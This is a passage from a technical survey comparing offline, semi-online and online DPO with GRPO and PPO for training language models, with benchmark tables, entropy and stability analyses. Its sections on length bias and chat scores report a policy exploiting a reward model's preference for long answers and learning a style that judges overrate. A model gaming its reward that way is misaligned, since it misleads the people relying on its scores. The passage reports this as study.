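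The gap to offline DPO is larger than that and appears on every test. Four separate runs with fresh or fairly fresh responses all beat offline DPO. But all four are compared with the same offline run, so if that run scored low by chance, every gap would be inflated.

The training settings could also favor one loss, because DPO and GRPO shared a learning rate and optimizer settings within each task. If GRPO works best with different settings, the table understates its performance. The researchers tried three group sizes and report the best in the table. They also tried dividing the GRPO loss by response length, as the original version does, but found training less stable, so the result applies to a modified GRPO without this division.

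Besides the loss function, online DPO and GRPO differ in how many responses they learn from and, on mathematics, in how they handle the reference model. A tie in the scores could therefore come from several effects that cancel each other out.

Lanchantin and colleagues also didn't run GRPO on old responses, leaving that for future work. Their results therefore let us divide the gap between DPO and GRPO in only one order, by changing the data first and the loss second. The results can't show whether old responses would hurt GRPO more than DPO.

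### Results on instruction following

The researchers evaluated the instruction-following models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer, adjusting for length. Arena-Hard uses difficult questions from real users. The judges were GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o.

| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
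|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO ($s$ = ∞) | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s$ = 10) | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s$ = 5) | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO ($s$ = 1) | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO ($s$ = 1) | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the judges, online DPO's AlpacaEval win rate is about 58% higher than offline DPO's, and its Arena-Hard score is about 44% higher. The paper's text gives 56.6% and 45.6%, which are the figures you get if you swap the two middle columns. A later table in the paper repeats the GPT-4o scores for the starting model and online DPO, and they match the column order above.

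Fresh responses raise DPO's score by 12 to 30 points, depending on the column. Among the settings that the paper lists, the DPO runs in this table differ only in $s$, and all of them use a frozen reference model. The instruction-following test therefore isolates the effect of fresh data better than the other test does.

Online data is still more varied as well as fresher. Offline training reuses the same responses to the 1,000 prompts for up to 48 passes, while online training generates new ones each time, so online DPO learns from many more distinct responses. Tang and colleagues separated freshness from variety by shuffling the data from an online run, but Meta's study includes no equivalent test. Repetition should matter less in mathematics, which had more than 250,000 training problems, and the gain from online training was also smaller there. This comparison is only suggestive, because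 the two tasks are scored on different scales.

Changing the loss has a larger effect here than on mathematics. On AlpacaEval, GRPO scores 7.9 points lower than online DPO with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, and 3.7 points lower with GPT-4o. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scores 5.1 points lower with GPT-4-1106 but 3.9 points higher with GPT-4o, at 54.3 to 50.4. The 95% confidence intervals for those last two scores don't overlap, so the small number of test questions is unlikely to explain GRPO's lead.

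The judges' preferences probably explain the reversal. Changing the judge moves the difference between the same two models by nine points. It also moves DPO at $s$ = 10 from level with online DPO on Arena-Hard to more than seven points behind. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that online DPO is slightly better than GRPO on this task. Three of the four columns support this conclusion, but the disagreement between judges is about as large as the difference between the losses. Online DPO's advantage over offline DPO is larger than this disagreement and holds with either judge.

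### Length bias in the reward model

Responses generally grew longer during the online and semi-online instruction-following runs, because Athene-RM-8B tends to score long answers higher and the policy learned to exploit this. To limit the effect, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest length-normalized reward on about 470 held-out prompts. AlpacaEval also corrects for length, so length alone is unlikely to explain gains of more than 20 points. The researchers acknowledge that some exploitation of the reward model may remain.

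Other results in the paper suggest that the chat scores measure something fairly narrow. After online DPO on WildChat, the model's accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on Math500 and from 23.7% to 15.0% on AMC23. Yet it scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval with the GPT-4o judge, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has almost nine times as many parameters and gets 67.2% on Math500, scored 43.5. The smaller model probably learned a way of answering that the reward model and the GPT-4 judges both score highly, since training on 1,000 prompts seems unlikely to have made it better than the larger one in general.

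Online DPO on mathematics alone, by contrast, improved chat performance, raising the AlpacaEval score from 32.0 to 36.2. The researchers then trained a model on both tasks at once, using the verifier to score the mathematics and the reward model to score the chat responses. It reached 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. The drop in mathematics therefore comes from training on chat alone, not from online DPO itself. Because of cost, they ran these mixed experiments only with online DPO, so it is unknown whether GRPO would show the same drop or recovery.

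Exploitation of the reward model also makes the losses harder to compare. Online DPO and GRPO may optimize against the same reward model to different degrees, and a model optimized further would tend to win more comparisons until its quality falls. For this reason, Tang and colleagues compared their models at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Meta's tables compare the selected checkpoint of each run, so online DPO's lead on AlpacaEval may reflect a different amount of optimization rather than a better loss. This problem affects the mathematics results less, because a verifier doesn't give longer answers higher scores.

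### Entropy collapse

A model can get better at mathematics while its answers become more and more alike. The researchers tracked this through the entropy of the next-token distribution:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the researchers averaged $H_t$ over all the tokens in the sampled responses. If only two tokens are possible, the entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. When entropy is low, repeated samples for the same prompt will be mostly the same.

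On mathematics, entropy fell sharply in the online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO runs, although average response length stayed stable. The collapse thus doesn't depend on GRPO's way of weighting responses. Meta's results point to training on the model's own recent output with a right-or-wrong reward, which all these runs have in common.

Offline DPO showed no such fall in entropy, but this may be an artifact of the measurement. The researchers computed entropy on the training responses, which in the offline run came from the starting model. The trained model could have become nearly deterministic in its own answers without this being visible in the entropy measured on those older responses. Sampling new responses from the offline model would show whether this happened.

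Entropy fell less on instruction following. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this may be because of the task, where improvement is gradual and the reward is a score instead of binary, or because of the use of a reward model. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

Low entropy can eventually slow learning with both losses, because neither provides a training signal when all the samples for a problem agree. The researchers tried to prevent the collapse by rewarding entropy in the DPO objective, with four coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.0005. None of these gave a simple way to keep entropy stable throughout online training.

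### Adding a likelihood term

Earlier work on iterative DPO tried to keep the preferred response from losing probability by adding its negative log-likelihood to the loss, and it reported better results:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the earlier example, where the preferred response's probability fell from 1% to 0.5% and the rejected one's from 1% to 0.05%, the DPO loss fell by 0.11. With $\alpha$ = 1, the added term rises by 0.69, so the update raises the combined loss.

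Lanchantin and colleagues added this term to online and semi-online DPO on mathematics, with $\alpha$ = 1. It improved neither the reward on validation problems nor the entropy. According to them, the term had little to correct because the preferred responses did not become much less probable in their runs.

This is consistent with the expected effect of fresh data and with the steeper drop that Tang and colleagues saw in offline training. In an online run, the current policy has just produced the preferred response. If an update makes such responses rarer, they also appear less often in later pairs, and the loss stops acting on them. Showing that stale data creates the need for the likelihood term would require an offline run with that term, but the reported tests cover only online and semi-online training.

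The researchers also tried making better use of the responses that DPO discards, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses. Neither changed performance substantially.

### Keeping online DPO stable

Online DPO did not work reliably with every setting. The researchers often saw a run make good progress and then suddenly diverge, and they traced part of the problem to Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into parameter updates. Adam divides a running average of each gradient by a measure of its recent size, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. For a gradient that stays at a value $g$, the update is proportional to

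$$\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

If $g$ is $10^{-6}$ and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, this ratio is 0.99, so a tiny gradient causes almost as large an update as a big one. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the ratio falls to 0.0099, about a hundred times smaller, while a gradient of $10^{-2}$ still gives 0.99. The larger $\epsilon$ keeps the model from taking full-sized steps when the gradient is mostly noise. It also slows learning, which a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can offset.

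The mathematics runs used the larger value, and the instruction-following runs used the smaller one. Someone who repeated the mathematics comparison with the smaller value might see online DPO collapse, and could easily blame the DPO loss for a problem with the optimizer.

### Evidence from other models

In their June 2025 paper, Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one starting model because of limited computing resources. Later work with other models supports parts of their result, though it used different experimental designs.

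Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on instruction following with DPO, GRPO and KTO, a loss that uses individual responses marked as good or bad. In their online runs, the policy generated eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. The policy generated new responses after every 32 updates on these pairs, so $s$ was 32. They chose this interval because sampling at every step was slower and gave worse results. This agrees with Meta's finding that responses need not be completely fresh.

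Their design removes one of the differences between DPO and GRPO that were present in Meta's study, the number of responses each loss learned from. GRPO received the same kind of pair as DPO and treated it as a group of two. With two responses and a division by the standard deviation, the advantages are always 1 and −1, so GRPO could not use the size of the rewards. For all three losses, the AlpacaEval win rate was 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with online training as with offline training. In Meta's study, the ratio for DPO was just under 1.6 with either judge.

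The offline and online runs in that experiment used the same prompts and reward model, but the offline responses came from other models, and the online runs refreshed the reference model every round. Either difference may explain some of the gain. Meta's instruction-following runs avoid both differences, so the two experiments together are stronger evidence for fresh data than either is alone. But both start from instruction-tuned Llama 3 models of the same size, so a shared result could still be specific to that family.

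Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained Qwen2.5-7B as well as Llama-3.1-8B either to answer directly or to write out their reasoning first, using about 7,500 WildChat prompts and a reward model. At first sight, their results contradict Meta's. The table shows the average score over seven benchmarks of chat, writing, instruction following and knowledge.

| Starting model | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
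|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct answers | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct answers | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with reasoning | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |

GRPO leads DPO by 2.8 to 6.0 points. Bhaskar and colleagues call their DPO "on-policy", but they note under their table of settings that the initial model generated the responses before DPO training began. They therefore compared offline DPO ($s$ = ∞) with online GRPO. Both methods generated eight responses per prompt and made about 120 updates, a closer match than in many comparisons. However, DPO's learning rate was less than a third of GRPO's in these runs, and DPO used older data, as in the usual comparison. The gap is therefore compatible with Meta's finding that fresh data, not the loss, accounts for most of GRPO's lead.

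The PPO column is harder to explain by fresh data alone. PPO and GRPO both learned from new responses, with the same number of samples per prompt, but GRPO scored 0.9 to 4.0 points higher. Meta's tie is specific to DPO and GRPO, and an online DPO run in this setting could have scored anywhere between the first column and the last, or beyond it.

Whether fresh data works better than static data can depend on the starting model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun and colleagues found that on-policy data was three times as effective as static data for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open model. They propose that preference training has two stages. A model first needs diverse data to acquire the preferences, and later benefits more from high-quality data that refines them.

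Meta's researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through a long process of preference training. On Sun's account, it was probably in the later stage, where a Llama model gains the most from training on its own responses. If they had started from a model like Zephyr, offline DPO might have matched or beaten online DPO, and GRPO's apparent advantage in the usual comparison might have been much smaller.

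## GRPO trained on old responses

Meta's study did not run GRPO on old responses, but other groups have since done so, mostly for engineering reasons. Responses vary greatly in length, so a run that needs fresh data has to wait for the slowest one before updating the policy. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO makes this delay worse, because it can't compute any advantage until the whole group is complete. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating responses on some processors while others update the policy. The responses then usually come from a slightly older policy, although *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a way to overlap the two jobs using only fresh data.

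### How the ratio corrects for an older policy

Suppose the old policy gave a response a probability of 1% and the current policy gives it 2%. Old data contain this response half as often as fresh data would, so counting it twice corrects the imbalance. In general, for any quantity $f$ and any old policy that can produce everything the current one can:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\,f(y)\Big]$$

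This is exact but hard to use, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the response's ratio is about 21,000. If each becomes 1% less probable, it is about 0.00004. A few responses would then dominate every update.

GRPO therefore weights each token by its own ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this gives only an approximate gradient, and that theory supports the approximation as long as the two policies stay close. The ratio corrects for how likely the current policy is to choose a token at a given point, but not for how likely it is to reach that point or how it would continue afterwards.

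GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a correct first step gets a negative advantage if the solution later goes wrong. Without clipping, and ignoring GRPO's divisions by length and standard deviation, this would only add noise, because the same step also appears in successful solutions and the errors average out. Clipping prevents them from averaging out, because the sign of the advantage determines which limit applies. PPO estimates an advantage for each token, so it can credit a correct step even when the solution fails. The Meta researchers' doubt about borrowing PPO's correction therefore matters most when the data are old, because clipping is then frequent.

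The table shows the weight on the direction that makes a token more probable, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The old policy generated this token with probability 0.20, in a group of eight responses of which two were correct.

| Current probability | Ratio | Token in a correct response | Token in an incorrect response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0.12 | 0.6 | 1.04 | 0 |

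When the token's probability is 0.30, the correct response no longer affects it, even if updates on other prompts caused the increase. An incorrect response containing the token still lowers its probability, with 1.5 times the original weight. As the data age, more tokens leave the range and the policy learns less from each response.

The DPO loss has no ratio to the model that wrote the responses, so it treats old and new pairs alike.

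### A lower bound on improvement

Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, asked when an update on old responses still improves the policy. Let $\pi_k$ be the current policy, $\alpha$ the older policy that generated the responses, $\pi$ the policy after the update and $J$ the expected reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove for each prompt that

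$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_\alpha(\pi) \;-\; 2\,\frac{1-\sigma_\alpha}{\sigma_\alpha}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\alpha) \;-\; 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_k,\alpha)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_\alpha(\pi)$, is the GRPO advantage averaged over old responses, each weighted by its full ratio. TV is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The last term is a penalty for staleness, which is zero for fresh data and grows as the current policy moves away from the one that generated the responses.

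The middle term depends on $\sigma_\alpha$, the standard deviation of the reward under the old policy. For right-or-wrong rewards this is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. The factor $(1-\sigma_\alpha)/\sigma_\alpha$ is 1 when half the responses are correct, 2.3 when a tenth are and 9 when a hundredth are. It would become infinite when all responses are correct or all are incorrect, but a small added constant prevents division by zero. According to the theory, training therefore needs an old policy close to the current one and prompts that get both correct and incorrect responses.

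The bound is too loose to guarantee progress in practice. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are correct, and an update on fresh data moves 10% of the probability from incorrect responses to correct ones. The true improvement is 0.1. The first term is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the penalty is also 0.2, so the bound is 0, which guarantees only that the policy won't get worse. The bound can't exceed 0 for any right-or-wrong reward, because $\sigma_\alpha$ never exceeds 0.5 (again apart from the small constant). The proof includes a factor of two that is unnecessary for rewards between 0 and 1, and without it the bound in this example is exactly 0.1. The theorem is still useful for identifying what makes old data risky, but it doesn't set a limit on how old the data can be.

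Mroueh and colleagues also derive a new clipping range from this analysis. It is centered on the current policy's ratio to the old one, so it limits only the latest update. If that ratio is already 1.5, the range is 1.3 to 1.7 instead of 0.8 to 1.2. In their experiments, however, they set the center back to 1 because training was more stable that way. Their runs therefore test ordinary GRPO clipping on old responses, the combination missing from the earlier comparisons.

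### Data up to nine updates old

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and rewarded correct answers. In the stale run, $s$ was 10, so responses were up to nine updates old.

| GRPO version | Highest GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fresh responses | 45% |
| Fresh responses, ignoring prompts whose responses all score the same | 50% |
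| Responses up to nine updates old | 50% |

The run on fresh responses was unstable. Using older responses stabilized it, but ignoring prompts whose responses all score the same also stabilized it and gained as much. Those prompts affect the policy only through the KL penalty, so ignoring them just switches off the penalty there. The instability of the fresh run therefore probably had more to do with the training settings than with freshness.

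A second experiment gives a fairer comparison. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 40,000 mathematics questions, again with $s = 1$ and $s = 10$. In both runs, the model's best score rose from 29% to 32% on AIME 2024 and from 83% to 87% on Math500. Averaged over the checkpoints they evaluated, accuracy on Math500 was 85.2% with fresh responses and 84.7% with old ones. Using responses up to nine updates old therefore lowered accuracy by at most half a point in one pass through the data.

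### Longer delays and collapse

Longer delays do more harm. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B-Base with 4, 8 or 16 updates on each batch of generated responses. After 1,600 updates, average accuracy was lower with 16 updates per batch than with 4 for GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. *BAPO* (2025), the adaptive-clipping paper, not the preference-learning one of the same name, reports that as GRPO's data get older, entropy falls faster, more tokens reach the clipping limits and training becomes less stable.

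In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the synchronization interval together. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using standard GRPO without extra corrections for staleness. The table shows the update at which the training reward suddenly collapsed. The results were the same for both model sizes.

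| Learning rate | $s$ = 8 | $s$ = 16 | $s$ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | No collapse | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | No collapse | No collapse | 320 |

Doubling the interval halves the highest safe learning rate, so whether a run collapses depends on the product of the two. Runs collapsed when the product was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more, but not when it was $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less. This is because the learning rate determines how far the policy moves in each update. Ten updates at a low rate can leave the policy closer to the old one than two at a high rate, so the number of updates is only a rough measure of how stale the data are.

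Among the runs that collapsed, the interval did not affect when they collapsed. Halving the learning rate doubled the time to collapse, so a run with a lower learning rate can stay stable for longer and still collapse. To check that the stable runs weren't just slow to collapse, Song and colleagues trained the larger model at $s = 32$ with four learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $8 \times 10^{-8}$. All four runs were still stable after about 1,400 updates.

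The sweep has no run with $s = 1$. At the two highest learning rates, where every interval tested led to collapse, fresh data might not have helped either. At the two lower rates, the stable runs differ from the others only in the interval, so staleness is part of the cause. Most settings had only one run, though three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at $s = 32$ collapsed at the same points.

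The boundary also doesn't hold in other experiments. Mroueh and colleagues' GSM8K run was stable with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and an $s$ of 10, although the product of the two was more than 15 times as high as the lowest one at which Song and colleagues saw a collapse. The models and training settings differed, and even in Song and colleagues' own experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lasted twice as long as the Llama models at the same learning rate.

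### Clipping matters more than the ratio

If the ratio makes old data usable, removing it should make training less effective. Yao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with three versions of the loss. The first kept both the ratio and clipping, the second used the ratio only to decide which tokens to clip, and the third had neither the ratio nor clipping. In one setting, the responses were between 8 and 23 updates old.

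The first two versions performed almost identically to each other and to GRPO, while the third collapsed. The ratio therefore seems to help on old data mainly by determining when to stop changing a token, rather than by reweighting the responses. The theoretical objections to the token-level ratio also matter less in practice, because they concern the weights, which make little difference.

The researchers explain the result with a derivation that doesn't assume fresh data. They start from the goal of raising reward while staying close to the current policy, as in the derivation of DPO, but with the current policy in place of the frozen reference model. For the best policy $\pi$, every pair of responses satisfies

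$$r_1 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_k(y_1|x)} \;=\; r_2 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_k(y_2|x)}$$

where $\tau$ is the price of moving away from the current policy. Penalizing the squared difference between the two sides and taking one gradient step weights each response by its reward minus the group mean. This is GRPO's update without the ratio, clipping or division by the standard deviation, and it is valid whichever model wrote the responses.

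A valid update can still lead to a suboptimal policy if the data never change. In an example from the paper, three possible answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and an old policy produces them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.58, so the second answer has an advantage of 0.22 and the best answer has an advantage of 0.42. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's frequency gives total weights of 0.132 for the second answer and 0.042 for the best, so training on these data converges on the second-best answer.

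Fresh responses would correct this. As the worst answer disappears, the mean reward of new responses rises above 0.8, and the second answer starts to count as below average. With old responses, the mean stays at 0.58, and the second answer still counts as above average. Fresh data therefore helps GRPO partly by updating the mean against which it compares each response.

Yao and colleagues also tried a much wider clipping range, from 0.4 to 3 instead of 0.8 to 1.2, without using the ratio as a weight. The policy learned faster and stayed stable as long as they regularly updated the generating model. Raising the learning rate of standard GRPO did not produce the same gain. They then tested fully offline training, in which the starting model wrote all the responses. In this test, faster learning made training less stable, and none of their settings achieved both speed and stability.

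### Losses designed for old data

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about clipping. With very stale data, widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored fast early learning, so the old responses still contained useful information. But training could later collapse, which the paper attributes to tokens with a negative advantage that the current policy has already made much less probable. With a lower limit of 0, clipping never stops the loss from lowering the probability of these tokens further.

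In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) propose a loss called M2PO that clips far fewer tokens. It limits the second moment of the ratios, a measure of their spread that is most sensitive to extreme values, instead of applying one fixed limit to every token. They report that standard GRPO loses accuracy on stale responses, while M2PO matches the accuracy of training on fresh ones even when all the data are at least 256 updates old. They tested M2PO on six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and on eight mathematics benchmarks.

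Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, change the size of the update instead. They found that on stale data a few responses get very large ratios and dominate the gradient. The effective sample size shows how serious this is:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. If 64 responses have equal weights, the effective sample size is 64. If one of them has 63 times the weight of each of the others, it falls to about 4. Their method lowers the learning rate when this number drops and uses a different baseline for the advantages. They report stable training with data 128 updates old. This fits the finding of Song and colleagues that staler data require smaller steps.

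The correction in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* raised accuracy at all three delays, but accuracy was still lower at a delay of 16 updates than at 4. A modified loss can therefore reduce the harm from old responses without eliminating it. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) replaces GRPO with a method designed for old data, which matched or outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics and programming.

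### Whether DPO tolerates old data better

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared several losses on increasingly old data. They used PPO, online DPO and RLOO to train a 410-million-parameter model to summarize posts. Like GRPO, RLOO compares rewards with a baseline estimated from several samples instead of a second network. The model generated enough responses for $N$ updates at a time, with $N$ ranging from 1 to 64, and each run had 256 updates. At $N = 64$, the responses came from only four versions of the model, including the starting one.

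PPO did best with fresh responses, and $N = 2$ was almost as good. At $N = 4$, online DPO already won more comparisons than PPO while staying closer to the starting model. At $N = 64$, online DPO was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. PPO has both the ratio and clipping, and RLOO had been modified to cope better with stale data, but these corrections did not make either method more robust than online DPO.

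Online DPO generated two responses per prompt, which could also have made it robust to old data. To test this, the researchers trained on only the better of two responses, but performance still fell as the data aged. They suggest that DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one. The evidence for this is mixed, because in Tang and colleagues' test with shuffled data, learning from the better response alone held up better than a pairwise loss.

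Old responses hurt larger policies less. With 2.8 billion parameters, online DPO at $N = 64$ came close to its best result. Noukhovitch and colleagues also ran online DPO with responses exactly one update old, which lets generation and training run in parallel. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained this way won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, the same as with fresh responses, and training took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% with old responses and 52.2% with fresh ones, and training with old responses took 129 minutes instead of 218.

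Their study did not include GRPO, and none of these papers reports results for DPO and GRPO trained on the same old responses under the same judge. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* used both online DPO and a GRPO variant as baselines, but to test a third loss. The best available evidence is indirect. In Meta's mathematics runs, DPO did as well at $s = 100$ as at $s = 1$, whereas standard GRPO lost accuracy or collapsed at intervals of 8 to 32 in some experiments. However, learning rates and models differed between these studies, and Meta's DPO was unstable at $s = 100$ on instruction following.

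These results make it unlikely that the GRPO loss alone explains GRPO's usual lead over offline DPO. Standard GRPO appears to need recent data at least as much as DPO does, and it can lose its lead within tens of updates if the learning rate is high. With a modified loss or smaller steps, it can use responses more than a hundred updates old, but in those experiments the model generating the responses still improved during training. Fully offline GRPO is the counterpart to offline DPO, and the one test of it here, by Yao and colleagues, had to give up speed to stay stable.

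## Iterative DPO and rejection sampling against GRPO and PPO in mathematics

DPO runs on mathematics often fall between fully offline and fully online training. Iterative DPO generates new responses only at the start of each round, so its refresh rate can be in the range that Meta's study didn't test, between every 100 updates and never. In early 2025, two projects claimed that a model trained this way performs nearly as well as one trained with reinforcement learning. The credibility of these claims depends a good deal on who trained the reinforcement-learning models in the comparison.

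### Four rounds on grade-school problems

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat, an older open model from Meta, for four rounds on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. In each round the current model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, ten pairs per problem, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. If the model found no correct solution, they used the human-written one from the dataset. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Generation ran on eight V100 processors and training on 64 A100s.

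A second round brings more data as well as fresher data. To separate the two effects, Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in a single round, still taking all the model-written solutions from the starting model. That gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% for two rounds. Responses from the updated model therefore seem to help more than extra pairs from the starting model, although the second round also reset the reference model to the model trained in the first.

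Their loss was DPO plus the likelihood term that Lanchantin and colleagues later found useless in online runs. The term helped much more here. Without it, DPO on the same first-round pairs reached only 61.8%, less than the 65.2% from fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), however, adding the term to three rounds of DPO lowered the scores. Two runs both called iterative DPO can thus differ by several points because of this term.

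Pang and colleagues trained the DPO and fine-tuning baselines themselves, from the same Llama model. Their result shows that repeated rounds help DPO, but they did not run PPO or GRPO, so they could not compare DPO with reinforcement learning.

### Online-DPO-R1

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in their project Online-DPO-R1. DeepSeek had just released its reasoning model R1, and several groups had reproduced part of its success with PPO and a rule that checks answers. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether simpler methods would do as well. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, and took problems from NuminaMath and the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

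In each round of their iterative DPO, the latest policy generated several responses to each problem, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preference pair. They also tried RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a form of rejection sampling that follows almost the same procedure but trains only on the good responses.

The scores below come from the model card for *Qwen2.5-7B-DPO*, which the group published under the name RLHFlow. Minerva Math contains quantitative science and mathematics questions, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems. The last column averages Math500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, which have hundreds of problems each. It leaves out AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and AMC23, which has 40.

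| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | Math500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | All five | Three larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.7 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 27.2 |
| RAFT | 20.0 | 55.0 | 77.6 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 44.4 | 48.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.7 | 62.5 | 76.8 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 62.5 | 79.4 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 20.0 | 62.5 | 73.2 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 44.4 | 46.4 |
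| Fine-tuned model, then iterative DPO | 30.0 | 62.5 | 84.4 | 33.5 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

The group trained the PPO, DPO and RAFT models itself, so the differences between them don't come from another team's data. From the same starting point, PPO beats iterative DPO by 4.8 points on the five-test average. But more than two thirds of that lead comes from AIME, where the scores correspond to 13 correct answers out of 30 for PPO and 8 for DPO. On the three larger tests, the lead is 2.5 points. DPO's lead over RAFT depends even more on the small tests, and RAFT is slightly ahead on the larger ones.

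PPO scored higher than iterative DPO when both started from the base model. RLHFlow describes the iterative DPO and RAFT models as comparable to PPO, and the best DPO model matches PPO's five-test average and scores 4.3 points higher on the larger tests. But before DPO, the group fine-tuned that model on example solutions, which alone raised the five-test average from 30.2 to 44.4. There is no PPO run from the fine-tuned model, so the fair comparison is between the two runs that started from the base model.

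The model card also lists GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a model that another team trained with reinforcement learning. All three differ from the DPO model in their data, and two also differ in their base model, so comparing them with it provides very little evidence about the loss.

### DPO-VP and its borrowed baselines

A second project from early 2025 made the stronger claim that several rounds of DPO match the performance of reinforcement learning with much less compute. Its model, Qwen2.5-7B-DPO-VP, started from the same Qwen base. VP stands for verifiable pairs, each with one response that the verifier marked correct and one it marked incorrect. The training problems were 8,000 of the harder MATH questions.

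Training ran for six rounds. The developers generated responses at a temperature of 0.7 in the first three, 1.0 in the next two and 1.2 in the last. A higher temperature makes the sampler choose improbable tokens more often. They raised it because accuracy had almost stopped improving after three rounds and they wanted more varied responses. Pang and colleagues had similarly raised it from 0.8 to 1.3 after two rounds, hoping to still get enough wrong answers. This complicates a study of freshness because responses sampled at 1.2 come from the latest parameters but not from the model's distribution at its normal temperature.

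The two closest competitors, SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, used the same base model and the same 8,000 problems. SimpleRL-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning with a verifier. PURE-VR also uses a verifier but distributes the credit for an answer differently over the steps of the solution.

| Model | Training | All five tests | Three larger tests | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
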